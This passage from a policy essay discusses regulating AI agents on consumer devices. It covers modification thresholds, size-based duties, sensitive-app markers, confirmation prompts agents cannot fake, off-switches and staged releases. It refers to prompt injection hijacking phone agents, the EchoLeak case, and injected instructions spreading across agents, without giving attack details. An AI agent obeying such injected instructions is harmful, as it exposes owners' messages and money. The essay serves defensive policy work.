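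Vendors might also try to add agents to devices that are exempt from the main rules. Products already on the market before December 2027 are subject to those rules only after a substantial modification. Orrick explains that an update can count as one if it changes the product's purpose or significantly alters its security risks. Adding an agent that can operate other apps seems to meet that test, and regulators should confirm this before the deadline.

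Stricter duties for vendors above a certain size are harder to design. The EU uses 45 million monthly users as one test for naming a gatekeeper, and a similar number could trigger outside assessment or more frequent drills. But CrowdStrike's faulty update did its damage on far fewer machines, because many of them ran critical services. A good threshold would count agents in use rather than devices sold, and set a lower limit for agents in essential services. It would also consider what the agent can do, since an assistant that only summarises text needs less supervision than one that can send money.

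### Duties that don't depend on the dispute

One hijacked phone can expose its owner's messages and money. That is enough to justify requiring platform vendors to provide cautious defaults, protection for sensitive apps, independent testing, incident reporting and continued repairs, even though nobody has shown how many devices a single prompt injection could reach. EchoLeak showed why companies that sell agents with similar access but no system privileges should have these duties too.

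Staged releases and off-switches matter because many devices can fail together. The risk of another faulty update like CrowdStrike's would justify them even if no attacker ever wrote a prompt injection that worked on everyone.

Only platform vendors can build the controls that every agent on the device has to obey, such as the marker for sensitive apps and confirmation prompts that an agent can't fake. They should therefore also have a duty to provide these controls and apply them to their own agents. This would make it harder to use security as a pretext for restricting rivals, because any restriction would also apply to the vendor's own product.

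The case for duties based on size alone depends heavily on how far agents share flaws and whether injections can spread. So does the case for limiting one agent's share of a critical industry, as Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems in 2003. Such a limit would be expensive and would achieve little if the replacement agents followed the same injected instructions.
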